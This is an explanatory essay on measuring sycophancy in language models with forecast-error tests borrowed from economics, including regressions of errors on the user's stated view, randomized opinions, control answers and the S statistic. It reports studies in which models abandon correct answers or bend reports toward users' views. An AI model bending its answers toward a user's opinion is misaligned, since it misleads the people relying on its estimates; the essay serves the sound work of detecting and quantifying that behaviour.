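# Testing whether a language model's answers are pulled toward the user's stated view, using forecast errors

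## Background: reports, beliefs and forecast errors

A user tells a language model that inflation will be 5% next year and asks for the model's own forecast. The model answers 4.4%. That may be its best estimate, or its best estimate may be lower and it shifted its answer toward the user's 5%. The transcript shows only the answer, so a reader can't tell which happened.

Economists face this problem with human forecasters, who may shade their published forecasts toward the consensus of their colleagues. They address it by waiting for the outcomes and examining the forecast errors. If a forecaster shades toward the consensus, the errors tend to fall in a direction that an observer could have predicted beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a model whose prompt contains the user's opinion.

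In the example, the 4.4% is the *report*, the answer the model gives. The 5% is the *stated view*, the estimate the prompt attributes to the user. The *belief* is the model's own best estimate given everything it has seen, including that this user expects 5%. "Belief" is shorthand here, not a claim about whether the model has an inner life. *Bending* means moving the report further toward the stated view than the view's value as evidence justifies.

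### Sycophancy, and why a changed answer does not prove it

Researchers usually call a model's lean toward the user's view sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the word for a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". They traced this behavior partly to training, because developers tune assistants on human ratings and raters are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. Usage has been loose since then. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, mention two authors who switched from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between drafts of the same paper written two months apart. They also point out that the older sense of the word, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human motive, which the narrower idea of bending does not require.

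A model can reasonably move its answer toward the user's view. As Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) stress in *BASIL*, a user's opinion is evidence, and a rational agent should treat it as such. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the failure is giving the user's assertion more weight than it warrants.

A little arithmetic shows how much turns on that amount. Suppose the model would have answered 3.5% had the user kept quiet. Suppose too that the model's errors and the user's are independent, and that neither party runs high or low on average. The best combined estimate then gives the user's number the weight

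w = m² / (m² + u²)

where m and u are the typical sizes (the standard deviations) of the model's and the user's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the user gets half the weight and the right answer is 4.25%. If the user's errors are typically twice as large, the weight falls to one fifth and the right answer is 3.8%. A report of 4.4% corresponds to a weight of 0.6, which is correct if the user's typical error is about four fifths of the model's and badly bent if the user is guessing. So asking the model again with the opinion removed would reveal the 3.5% without settling the matter.

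The early measures counted switched answers. Sharma and colleagues put factual questions to five assistants, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded how often each assistant gave up a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In a second test, the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Sharma and colleagues conceded that how far a model should defer is "a nuanced question", and they did not try to answer it with these counts.

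Such counts are also sensitive to wording. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited a later benchmark of this type using small open models. When they changed only the user's objection, so that it named a specific answer, the share of replies matching the user's assertion rose by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. An objection that names an answer arguably carries more information than a bare "are you sure?", so part of that rise could be reasonable, but we can't identify that part from a count alone.

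A low count doesn't mean good judgement either. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and on those the user's suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore resisted bad suggestions partly because it tended to resist suggestions in general.

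In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. The strongest models mostly stick to the correct answer when it can be checked on the spot. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering mechanics problems, a student insists that a correct solution is wrong; Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed the correct work 92.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 98.5%. A forecast, however, can't be checked when it is made.

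### Why the belief is out of reach

Many widely used models run on their companies' servers, so outsiders can only send and receive text. Asking such a model for its true belief produces another report, with the user's stated view still in the prompt. Atwell and colleagues accept this limit and treat the probabilities they elicit as "behavioral commitments", without claiming that they match any internal state. Another problem is that models' stated probabilities do not satisfy the basic axioms of probability, according to work by Freedman and Toni cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026). *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks for a probability in one conversation and an action in a separate one, then compares them.

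*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) makes the strongest case against too much pessimism. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's belief about a case as a hidden number that influences, with some noise, everything the model does on that case. They gave each model 16 different requests, some for probabilities and others for decisions or bets, for each of 500 cases in three settings: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and a plainly stated probability was a fairly good measurement of the hidden number. The results were much worse for weak models.

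So a capable model's stated probability carries some information about its belief. The method would still struggle to detect a pull toward the user's view. If the user's presence shifted all sixteen answers in the same direction, the inferred belief would shift too, and the pull would look like a real change in belief. Tests based on forecast errors avoid this problem because they don't estimate the belief. They need only the reports, the outcomes, and some information the reporter had seen.

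### Forecast errors and the orthogonality principle

A *forecast error* is the outcome minus the report. If inflation comes in at 3.9% after a report of 4.4%, the error is −0.5 percentage points, and the minus sign means the report was too high. A single error is weak evidence of whether an update was justified because, as Shapira and colleagues observe, good evidence sometimes favours a wrong answer and a baseless claim sometimes turns out to be right. Over several hundred questions, this luck tends to average out, provided the same surprise does not affect most of them at once.

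The *information set* is everything the reporter had available when it reported. For a professional forecaster, that might include the latest official statistics, colleagues' published forecasts and informal conversations. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* that enlarging the set never worsens the average score of an ideal forecast.

The best number for an honest forecaster to report depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be 2%, 3% or 7%. The mean is 4% and the median, or middle value, is 3%. The median is the better report if the penalty is the size of the miss. Squaring the miss penalizes large misses much more heavily, and the mean is then better because the squared misses add up to 14 for a report of 4% and 17 for a report of 3%.

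Most forecast tests assume squared-error scoring. In that case, as Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, set out, the best report is the mean of the outcome given the information set, and its error obeys

E[Y − R | I] = 0

Here Y is the outcome, R is the report and I is the information set. E[ … | I] is the average over everything that could still happen, given the information the reporter had. In words, nothing in the information set predicts the error. This is the *orthogonality principle*, and a test for violations of it is an *orthogonality test*.

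Suppose the errors average +0.3 on a group of questions that the forecaster could have recognised in advance. Adding 0.3 to each report in the group would have cut the group's average squared error by 0.3², or 0.09, so the original reports were not the best available.

The user's stated view is in the prompt, so it is part of the model's information set, and an honest and competent reporter's errors should be unrelated to it. Suppose a tester collects a few hundred questions on which the user's number was above the model's report, and the outcomes are on average 0.3 points below the reports. The reports were then too high when the user's number was higher still, which is the pattern we would expect if the model bends its reports toward the user's view. Insincere agreement would produce this pattern, and so would a sincere overestimate of how much users know.

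The choice of scoring matters because the best forecast can be biased under other penalties. Patton and Timmermann warn that earlier verdicts against forecasters may have been premature for this reason. People also differ in what they take a "forecast" to be. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, examined nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey about future earnings. The answers failed the test of rationality when treated as means or as medians, but passed when treated as modes (the single most likely values). With a language model, testers can at least specify in the prompt which quantity they want. The ambiguity mostly disappears for yes-or-no questions, because if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean is the probability of "yes".

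### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

The oldest standard test of this kind comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. Plot each forecast as a point, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical. Perfect forecasts would all lie on the diagonal where the two are equal. A regression finds the straight line that fits the actual points best, in the sense of making the squared vertical distances to it as small as possible:

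Y = a + bR + v

The intercept a is the height of the line where the forecast is zero. The slope b is how much the outcome rises, on average, when the forecast is one unit higher, and v is the scatter around the line. For a good forecaster, the fitted line should match the diagonal, so we test jointly whether a = 0 and b = 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean that when the forecast is two points higher, the outcome is on average only one point higher, so the forecasts swing too much.

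Subtracting R from both sides turns this into an orthogonality test, which checks whether the report predicts its own error. The left side becomes the forecast error, and the coefficient on R becomes b − 1. The report is the safest predictor to start with because it is always in the reporter's information set.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the test to business forecasts from 1953 to 1963. One set of forecasts for US gross national product gave an intercept of 33.3 (in billions of dollars) and a slope of 0.95, so a forecast of 450 corresponded to an actual value of about 461 on average. Most of the sets they tabulated failed the joint test, mainly because the forecasters underestimated national product and consumption.

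*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) applies the same regression to a similar problem, because an official inflation target, like a user's opinion, is a number the forecaster has seen and may have reasons to stay near. At longer horizons, the bank's forecasts varied less and the fitted line departed from the diagonal.

The test can also give false positives. *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Webb, 1987) simulated 1,000 randomly drifting series, each with the best possible forecasts. The test rejected the forecasts for 189 series, at a threshold that should reject about 50. This problem is less of a concern when a tester uses many unrelated questions instead of one drifting series. A more basic limit is that the equation doesn't include the user's stated view, so a slope that differs from 1 shows that something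 is wrong with the reports but not that the user caused it. Later tests therefore include the stated view, either as a predictor of the error or, in the S statistic, by counting how often reports overshoot on the user's side.

### Knowing what the reporter was shown

Researchers who test human forecasts largely have to guess the forecasters' information set. Economists have used survey forecasts to test theories of expectations for about fifty years, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field. The central theory, John Muth's rational expectations, originally assumed that everyone has access to all relevant information, but real forecasters do not. The person checking their work may also use revised statistics that did not yet exist or overlook data that they had, as Webb complained. Either mistake can make a sound forecaster look biased. Some economists have responded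 with tests that assume little about what people knew, such as those in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020).

The tester wrote the prompt, which removes much of the guesswork about what information the model had. The prompt included the 5%, in known words. Few studies of human forecasters can establish what their subjects had read this precisely. Even *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), which compares models with people on the forecasting site Metaculus, acknowledges that it cannot reproduce exactly what the human forecasters had seen.

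Besides the prompt, a model's information set includes whatever it absorbed in training and anything a search tool returns. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that these sources may include human forecasts of the same question, which the model can copy. An orthogonality test does not require a complete list of this information. Dimitriadis and colleagues assume in their tests that the forecaster's full information set is unknown and that the tester observes only some items in it. One item is enough to run the test, though a model that passes has passed only for that item.

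## How the tests work and what they measure

Let b be the model's belief, r its report, and u the user's stated view, meaning now the number itself and not the typical size of the user's errors. The simplest way to describe bending is as a weighted average:

r = (1 − λ)b + λu

λ (lambda) measures how far the model bends its report from its belief toward the user's number. At λ = 0 the model reports its belief, and at λ = 1 it repeats the user's number. The belief already takes the user's view into account as evidence, so λ measures only the shift beyond that. A negative λ means the report moves away from the user's number. Economists call this anti-herding when a forecaster moves away from the consensus.

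Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, make the same distinction. They call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to what the user already thought than the model's own best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. Using a single λ for every question is a simplification. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the distortion varies from answer to answer, and Conlon and Schwardmann model sycophancy as a fixed shift toward the user's leaning instead of a fixed proportion of the distance.

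Suppose the question is what percentage of voters will turn out in an election. The model's belief is 60, the user says 80, and λ is 0.2. The report is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64.

A small distance between the model's report and the user's number doesn't prove bending, because the model may already agree with the user. Suppose the user says 80. A model that believes 75 and reports 75 is 5 points away. A model that believes 60 and goes halfway to the user's number reports 70, which is 10 points away, even though only this second report is bent. In *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, Chen and Jiang (2005) made this objection to earlier studies of stock analysts. They showed that an analyst who exaggerates can still be closer to the consensus than one who herds, if the exaggerator has poorer private information.

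### Regressing the error on the gap

The outcome y differs from the belief by a surprise, e:

y = b + e

If the belief makes good use of the information set, nothing in that set predicts e. This is the orthogonality principle applied to the belief instead of the report. The tester can't observe b, but can get rid of it with a little algebra. Subtracting u from both sides of the bending formula gives

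r − u = (1 − λ)(b − u)

The left side is the gap between report and stated view, and bending has shrunk it. The same formula also gives the distance between the belief and the report:

b − r = λ(b − u)

Both equations contain b − u, so we can use the first to replace it in the second. Adding the surprise then turns b − r into the forecast error:

y − r = [λ / (1 − λ)] (r − u) + e

Once the outcome is known, everything here except e is observable. The tester collects many questions and regresses the errors on the gaps. The slope should be zero if the reports are not pulled toward the user's stated view, and λ/(1 − λ) if they are.

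In the turnout example, the average outcome over many such questions is 60 and the report is 64, so the average error is −4. The gap is 64 − 80 = −16. Dividing −4 by −16 gives a slope of 0.25, or 0.2/0.8. Dividing the slope by one plus the slope gives λ, which is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

A positive slope means that the model tends to disagree with the user in the right direction but by too little. When its report is below the user's stated view, the outcome is on average lower still, and when its report is above that view, the outcome is on average higher still.

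Chen and Jiang derived this regression for analysts by comparing the weight an analyst puts on private information with the efficient weight, which minimizes the squared errors. An analyst with λ = 0.2 uses 0.8 of the efficient weight. Chen and Jiang define the error as forecast minus outcome, so this analyst's slope would be −0.25, and a positive slope points to exaggeration. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, defines the error as outcome minus forecast, so a positive slope points to herding.

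Clements also shows that the tests can find herding among honest forecasters if the tester wrongly assumes they had seen the consensus. Clements therefore uses the consensus from the previous quarter's survey. A test of a language model doesn't need this lag if the tester puts the user's number in the prompt, because the tester then knows the model was given it.

The regression should include an intercept, which absorbs any general tendency to run high or low. If λ varies between questions, the slope is an average that gives the most weight to questions with large gaps, so it is worth running the regression separately for different topics or for large and small gaps. If the model bends so far that it simply repeats the user's number, the gap is zero on every question and there is no slope to estimate. Random noise in the reports pulls the slope downward and can hide bending.

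### Telling bending from hedging

A model may also shade its answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. Suppose it avoids strong probabilities and pulls each one a fifth of the way toward 50%. If it believes that an event has an 80% chance, it reports 74%. Events like this happen 80% of the time, so the average error is 6 points, and the report is 24 points above 50. The ratio is again 0.25. In general, if h is the amount of hedging,

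y − r = [h / (1 − h)] (r − 50) + e

The user's number does not appear in this equation, but the gap regression can still give a false alarm because the gap, r − u, includes the report. If the users' numbers are unrelated to the reports and have the same variance, the regression would give a slope of 0.125 on the gap for this hedging model. A tester who took that slope as evidence of bending would conclude that λ is about 0.11, even though the model ignored the user.

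The remedy is to enter the report and the stated view as separate predictors:

y − r = α + βr + γu + e

With bending of 0.2, β is 0.25 and γ is −0.25. They are equal and opposite because the expected error depends only on the difference between r and u. With hedging of 0.2, β is again 0.25, but γ is zero and the intercept is −12.5. The coefficient on the user's number, γ, therefore distinguishes bending from hedging.

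A model might both hedge and move toward the user. If it first hedges by a fifth and then moves a fifth of the way to the user's number, its report is 0.64b + 8 + 0.2u, and solving for b gives β = 0.5625 and γ = −0.3125. These coefficients are no longer equal and opposite, but −γ/(1 + β) still gives the weight on the user's number, which is 0.3125/1.5625 = 0.2.

This works only if r and u vary separately. Users and models often know the same things, so their numbers may rise and fall together. If they do, the data contain little information about which of the two predicts the errors, and the estimates will have large standard errors. The tester can avoid this by choosing the users' numbers.

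### Assigning the stated views at random

Suppose the tester draws a number at random for each question and writes it into the prompt as the user's opinion. It has no connection with the outcome, and a belief that treats it as worthless evidence doesn't depend on it either. From the equations above, the error is

y − r = λ(b − u) + e = −λu + (λb + e)

The part in brackets is unrelated to u. Regressing the error on the user's number alone therefore gives a slope of −λ.

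In the earlier turnout question, with a belief of 60, the model reports 64 if the prompt attributes 80 to the user, and the average error is −4. If the prompt attributes 40 to the user, the model reports 56 and the average error is +4. The error falls by 8 points as the user's number rises by 40, so the slope is −0.2.

Unlike the regression on the gap, this regression isn't biased by random variation in the model's answers. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. If a report happens to come out 3 points too high, the error is 3 points lower, but the user's number doesn't change. Because the variation is unrelated to the predictor, it makes the estimated slope less precise without biasing it. Hedging toward 50% doesn't produce a false alarm either, since the hedging is unrelated to the user's number, which the tester drew at random.

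The slope's standard error can be estimated in advance. If the errors have a standard deviation of about 10 points and the users' numbers have one of 20, 400 independent questions give a standard error of 10/(20 × √400), or 0.025. Bending of 0.2 would be eight standard errors from zero. A wider spread in the users' numbers would reduce the standard error further, but a model might reasonably treat a user who expects 3% turnout differently from one who expects 70%.

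In an experiment with random numbers, a negative slope shows that the model's reports were too close to numbers that deserved no weight. It doesn't show whether the model gives too much weight to the users it normally meets. Real users often know something, and a model that has learned to give their views a weight of 0.3 may be right to do so. It would probably give the random numbers the same weight, unless something in the prompt revealed that they were worthless. The slope would then be −0.3 even if the model were sincere and its habit served real users well.

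Outcomes also contribute little in this design. A random number can't predict the outcome, so the outcomes add only scatter, and the reports alone would show the same effect on average, as λ instead of −λ. We need outcomes when the users' views contain information and we want to know how much.

### Comparing the report with a control answer

For this the tester asks each question twice, in separate conversations, once with the user's view and once without it. The answer given without it is the control answer, c. The report can then be written as

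r = c + w(u − c)

where w is the share of the distance from the control answer to the user's number that the model travelled. Now let w* be the share that would have been right, judged by the outcomes:

y = c + w*(u − c) + e

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

y − r = (w* − w)(u − c) + e

So regressing the error on u − c gives a slope of w* − w. The *excess weight* is the negative of this slope, w − w*.

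In the earlier example, the user expected 5% inflation, the control answer was 3.5%, and the report was 4.4%, so w is 0.6. If outcomes on questions like this average 3.8%, w* is 0.2. The average error is then −0.6, and dividing it by the 1.5-point gap between the user's forecast and the control answer gives a slope of −0.4, so the excess weight is 0.4. If outcomes averaged 4.4% instead, the same report would have no excess weight, and if they averaged 4.7%, the model would have given the user's view too little weight.

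The tester can also estimate the two weights separately. Regressing r − c on u − c gives w, and regressing y − c on u − c gives w*. The difference, w − w*, equals the slope of the combined regression. Reporting both weights is useful because an excess weight of 0.1 could come from a model that gives a weight of 0.1 to users who know nothing, or from one that gives 0.7 to users whose views warrant 0.6.

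Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used a similar method with human forecasters. They worked with Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast company earnings. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid everyone else's forecasts from randomly chosen users and asked them for a "blind" forecast, which corresponds to the control answer. It then showed them the other forecasts and let them revise. Da and Huang compared how far the users moved with how far their blind forecasts had been from the consensus, and estimated that users gave the consensus a weight of about 0.53. People may be reluctant to abandon a number they have just committed to. Testing a language model avoids this problem, because a new conversation contains no memory of the first answer.

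Random variation and systematic error in the control answers can both distort the estimate. If the tester asks for the control answer only once, random variation in that answer changes u − c without changing the report, which pulls the slope toward zero. Averaging several control answers to each question reduces this problem. Systematic error can distort the estimate if, for example, the control answers are all too close to 50% and users tend to give more extreme numbers. The users' numbers would then seem to deserve some weight merely because moving toward them corrects that error. Adding c to the regression as a separate predictor helps to distinguish this correction from any useful information in the users' numbers, provided those numbers don't simply track the control answers.

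### Excess weight, influence and motive

Excess weight and λ are closely related. If the belief gives the user's view exactly the weight it deserves, then b = c + w*(u − c). Substituting this into the bending formula gives

w − w* = λ(1 − w*)

In the inflation example, the justified answer was 3.8%, and the report of 4.4% is halfway between that and the user's 5%. So λ is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.8 equals the excess weight of 0.4. The regression on the gap would have a slope of 1, because the average error and the gap are both −0.6. The same behavior therefore produces a slope of 1 in one regression and −0.4 in another, so slopes from different tests are comparable only after conversion.

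If influence means how far the user moved the answer, then w measures it and none of these numbers do. A model can pass every test despite a large w because the users were well informed, or fail despite a small w because they were guessing.

In Da and Huang's experiment, users who could see the consensus moved closer to it than users who could not. Yet when Da and Huang ran the Chen–Jiang regression on the forecasts of users who could see it, the slope was still about 0.46 in the direction of exaggeration. This suggests that the consensus influenced these forecasters a good deal, but they still gave it less weight than it deserved. Noise may account for some of the 0.46, since it pushes the slope in the same direction, so I would not put much trust in the exact figure.

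The tests don't reveal a motive either, since a sincere overestimate of how much users know can produce the same errors as a wish to please. The derivations above assumed that the model's belief reflected the evidence well. When it doesn't, the slope combines the error in that belief with any difference between the belief and the model's answer.

Cheng and Reshidi describe another way the same pattern can arise, even when nobody rewards agreement. In their theory, a company wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. A reliable model depends less on what the user already thought, so its answers are bolder, and a weaker model can imitate it by exaggerating. If users check every answer equally often, the weaker model does best by exaggerating. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, it does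 better by moving some answers toward the user's view, where they are checked less. A tester would find a positive λ on those answers but could not tell from the errors which of these causes produced it.

### The S statistic

Regression slopes depend on the sizes of the errors, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate them. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) proposed a test for financial analysts that uses only whether each outcome falls above or below the report. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, apply both this test and the regression of errors on gaps to exchange-rate forecasts running to December 2024.

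The test sorts the reports into those above the stated view and those below it, and asks how often each group overshoots, meaning that the report goes past the outcome in the direction away from the user. This gives two conditional probabilities:

P(y < r | r > u) and P(y > r | r < u)

The *S statistic* is the average of the two observed frequencies. It excludes cases where the report equals the stated view, since they belong to neither group, so a tester should count them separately. Otherwise a model could repeat the user's number on a third of the questions without the test detecting it.

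Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, explain why 0.5 is the benchmark. An honest forecaster who reports the median expects the outcome to fall above and below it equally often. Knowing the consensus should not change those odds, because the forecaster had already taken it into account. Both probabilities are therefore 0.5, and so is S. Bending moves the report toward the user's view, which leaves more of the possible outcomes on the side away from that view. Overshooting then becomes rarer and S falls below 0.5, while exaggeration raises S above 0.5.

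In the turnout example, suppose outcomes follow a bell curve centered on the belief of 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The report of 64 is below the user's 80, so it overshoots if turnout exceeds 64, which happens about 34% of the time. The table gives the results for other amounts of bending, assuming half the users are 20 points above the belief and half 20 points below. The reports shown are for users at 80.

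| λ | Report | Slope on the gap | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 56 | −0.17 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

S depends on both how much a model bends and how predictable the outcomes are. If the standard deviation were 20 instead of 10, bending of 0.2 would give an S of 0.42. Two models that bend equally may therefore have different values of S because they answered questions of different difficulty.

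Chen and Jiang use a similar count but pool all the forecasts into one frequency. Calculating a frequency for each group and then averaging the two protects better against general optimism. Suppose a model's reports run high on every question, whatever the user thinks. Reports above the stated view might then overshoot 60% of the time and those below it 40%, but S would still be 0.5. With 300 reports in the upper group and 100 in the lower, the pooled frequency would be 0.55, a false sign of exaggeration. The same cancellation gives some protection against shocks that move many outcomes at once.

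The standard error follows from the arithmetic of coin tosses. If a group contains n reports, each with a 0.5 chance of overshooting, the observed frequency has a variance of 0.25/n. Halving the sum of the two frequencies divides the variance of that sum by four. With n₊ reports above the stated view and n₋ below it, this gives

Var(S) = (1/16)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With 200 reports on each side, the variance is 0.000625 and the standard error is 0.025. If the user's stated view does not pull the model's answers in either direction, S should fall between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. The standard error also depends on how evenly the reports are split. If 350 of the 400 reports were above the stated view and only 50 below, it would rise to 0.038. Pierdzioch and colleagues add that the variance is largest when the true probabilities are 0.5, which makes the test slightly conservative in classifying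 a forecaster as herding.

### Why S fails on yes-or-no questions

Many forecasting questions ask for the probability that something will happen. S gives wrong answers on these because it tests medians. Dimitriadis and colleagues test forecasts of the mean with the error itself, but forecasts of the median with only its direction. A yes-or-no outcome is either 1 or 0, and its median is also 1 or 0 unless the chances are exactly even. A reported probability of 0.7 is a mean, so the outcome need not fall above and below it equally often.

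Suppose an honest model's probabilities average 0.7 on the questions where they are above the user's, and 0.3 where they are below. In the upper group, a report overshoots when the event doesn't happen, since 0 is less than any positive probability, and this occurs 30% of the time. In the lower group, a report overshoots when the event does happen, which is also 30% of the time. So S is 0.3. With 200 reports on each side, that is eight standard errors below 0.5 by the usual calculation, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model bends severely.

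The mistake can go the other way. Suppose users are overconfident. They say 95% where the model says 80%, and 5% where it says 20%. If the model is honest, its reports below the user's number overshoot 80% of the time, because those events usually happen, and its reports above the user's number overshoot 80% of the time as well. S is now 0.8, apparently a strong case of exaggeration. In general, an honest model's S on yes-or-no questions is

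½ − ½ (average report above the view − average report below the view)

A tester could use this as the benchmark instead of 0.5. Subtracting it from the observed S leaves half the difference between the two groups' average errors (the lower group's minus the other's). The count is then a comparison of average errors again, and a regression makes fuller use of the data.

The suitable regression is a test of calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. It extends the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression by adding the user's number:

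y = α + βr + γu + e

When probabilities are on the same 0-to-1 scale as the outcomes, an honest and well-calibrated model should have γ = 0 as well as the usual α = 0 and β = 1. Here β is 1 higher than the coefficient on r in the regression of errors on r and u. Bending of 0.2 and hedging of 0.2 both give β = 1.25, but bending gives γ = −0.25, while hedging gives γ = 0 and α = −0.125.

A simple way to picture γ is to look only at the questions on which the model reported 70%. If the user's view doesn't affect its reports, about 70% of those events should happen whatever the users thought. If λ is 0.2, the events happen only 65% of the time where the user said 90%, because the model's belief was 65% and the user's view raised the report to 70%. Where the user said 50%, they happen 75% of the time.

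The regression requires the tester to match each report with its own outcome. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* develops a test for cases where researchers have forecasts and outcomes in separate datasets that they can't link. For yes-or-no events, that test reduces to checking whether the average forecast equals the average outcome. A model that raised its forecasts for half its users and lowered them for the other half could pass this check, because the shifts could cancel out in the average.

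Yes-or-no outcomes contain less information than numerical ones, so the calibration regression needs many questions. If outcomes typically differ from the reports by about 0.45, and the users' numbers have a standard deviation of 0.25 that is unrelated to the reports, 400 questions give γ a standard error of about 0.09. Bending of 0.2 would be detectable, but not by a wide margin, and 1,600 questions would halve the standard error. The scatter is larger for reports near 50% than for those near 0 or 100%, so the standard errors need to allow for this. Even then they will be too small if the surprises on different questions are related.

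## Correlated errors and shared shocks

The standard errors so far rely on the assumption that surprises on different questions are unrelated. But errors can be related in at least three ways. A user and a model that read the same sources tend to be wrong together, which changes how much weight the user's view deserves. A single event can push many outcomes in the same direction, so a large set of questions may provide much less evidence than its size suggests. Different models also tend to miss the same questions, so finding the same pull in five models is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

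### Users and models that read the same sources

The formula for the user's weight, m² / (m² + u²), holds only if the user's errors are uncorrelated with the model's. If the user reads a misleading poll in the newspaper and the model finds the same poll through its search tool, both will be wrong in the same direction, and the user's number will add little to what the model already had.

Let σ_b be the typical size of the model's error before it hears from the user (the b stands for "before"), σ_u the typical size of the user's error, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. If the user's number gets a weight of w and the model's own estimate gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

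(1 − w)²σ_b² + w²σ_u² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_bσ_u

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w* = (σ_b² − ρσ_bσ_u) / (σ_b² + σ_u² − 2ρσ_bσ_u)

Bates and Granger worked out optimal weights for combining two forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the optimal weights for any number of forecasts, assuming squared-error scoring and forecasts whose errors average zero.

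In the earlier turnout question, the model would have said 60 on its own, and the user says 80. The model is typically off by 10 points and the user by 20.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Justified weight on the user | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 64.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 56.4 |

A report of 64 is exactly right if the errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the same report has an excess weight of 0.2.

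When ρ is 0.5, the user's error is the model's error plus unrelated noise, so the user's number is a noisy copy of the model's and can't improve it. Above 0.5, the user's error includes an enlarged version of the model's error. If the user's number is higher than the model's, the model's is then probably too high as well, and the best answer moves away from the user's. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which treats the same problem for physical measurements, gives the general rule that the less precise source should get no weight when ρ equals the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger, here 10/20. It also warns that the correlation has to be known accurately when the weight is negative.

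If the user and the model are equally accurate, the justified weight on the user's estimate is one half at any correlation below 1, but a higher correlation means that combining the estimates reduces the error less. If each has a typical error of 10 points, the combined estimate has a typical error of 7.1 points when their errors are independent and 9.7 points when the correlation is 0.9.

A tester who knew only the two track records might assume the errors are independent and calculate a justified weight of 0.2. If the true correlation is 0.5, the model should stay at 60, but this tester would call that stubborn and approve of a move to 64.

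The regression that uses the control answer avoids this mistake. With the outcome y, the control answer c and the user's number u, the two errors are y − c and y − u. The difference between the first and the second is u − c, which is the predictor in the regression. The slope from regressing y − c on u − c is therefore

Cov(y − c, u − c) / Var(u − c) = (σ_b² − ρσ_bσ_u) / (σ_b² + σ_u² − 2ρσ_bσ_u)

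This is the formula for w*. The tester doesn't have to estimate ρ, because shared errors already affect how well u − c predicts the outcome.

Economists have used regressions like this for decades to test whether one forecast adds anything to another. When the best combination gives all the weight to one forecast, that forecast "encompasses" the other. The Economics Network, a teaching resource, describes two common forms of the test. Fair and Shiller's uses both forecasts to predict the outcome, while Chong and Hendry's checks whether one forecast explains the other's error. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, found that the usual significance test can give misleading results when the errors don't follow a bell curve. Errors on yes-or-no questions don't, so the tester should use standard errors that don't rely on that assumption.

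The gap regression and the S statistic don't require independent errors either. If the user's number has already been given less weight in the belief to account for shared sources, it no longer predicts the error. Bernhardt and colleagues list correlated information among analysts first among the complications their test is robust to.

The evidence on the size of ρ is indirect. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, without showing the models the prices. The correlation between the size of a model's miss and the size of the market's miss ranged from 0.19 for Intellect-3 to 0.41 for Grok 4.1-fast. These figures ignore the direction of the misses, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

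Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, examined the direction of errors, but only as an average for each of five topics. Across those topics, the biases of human forecasters on Metaculus had a correlation of 0.87 with those of three language models on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, and −0.28 on later questions. With only five topics, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

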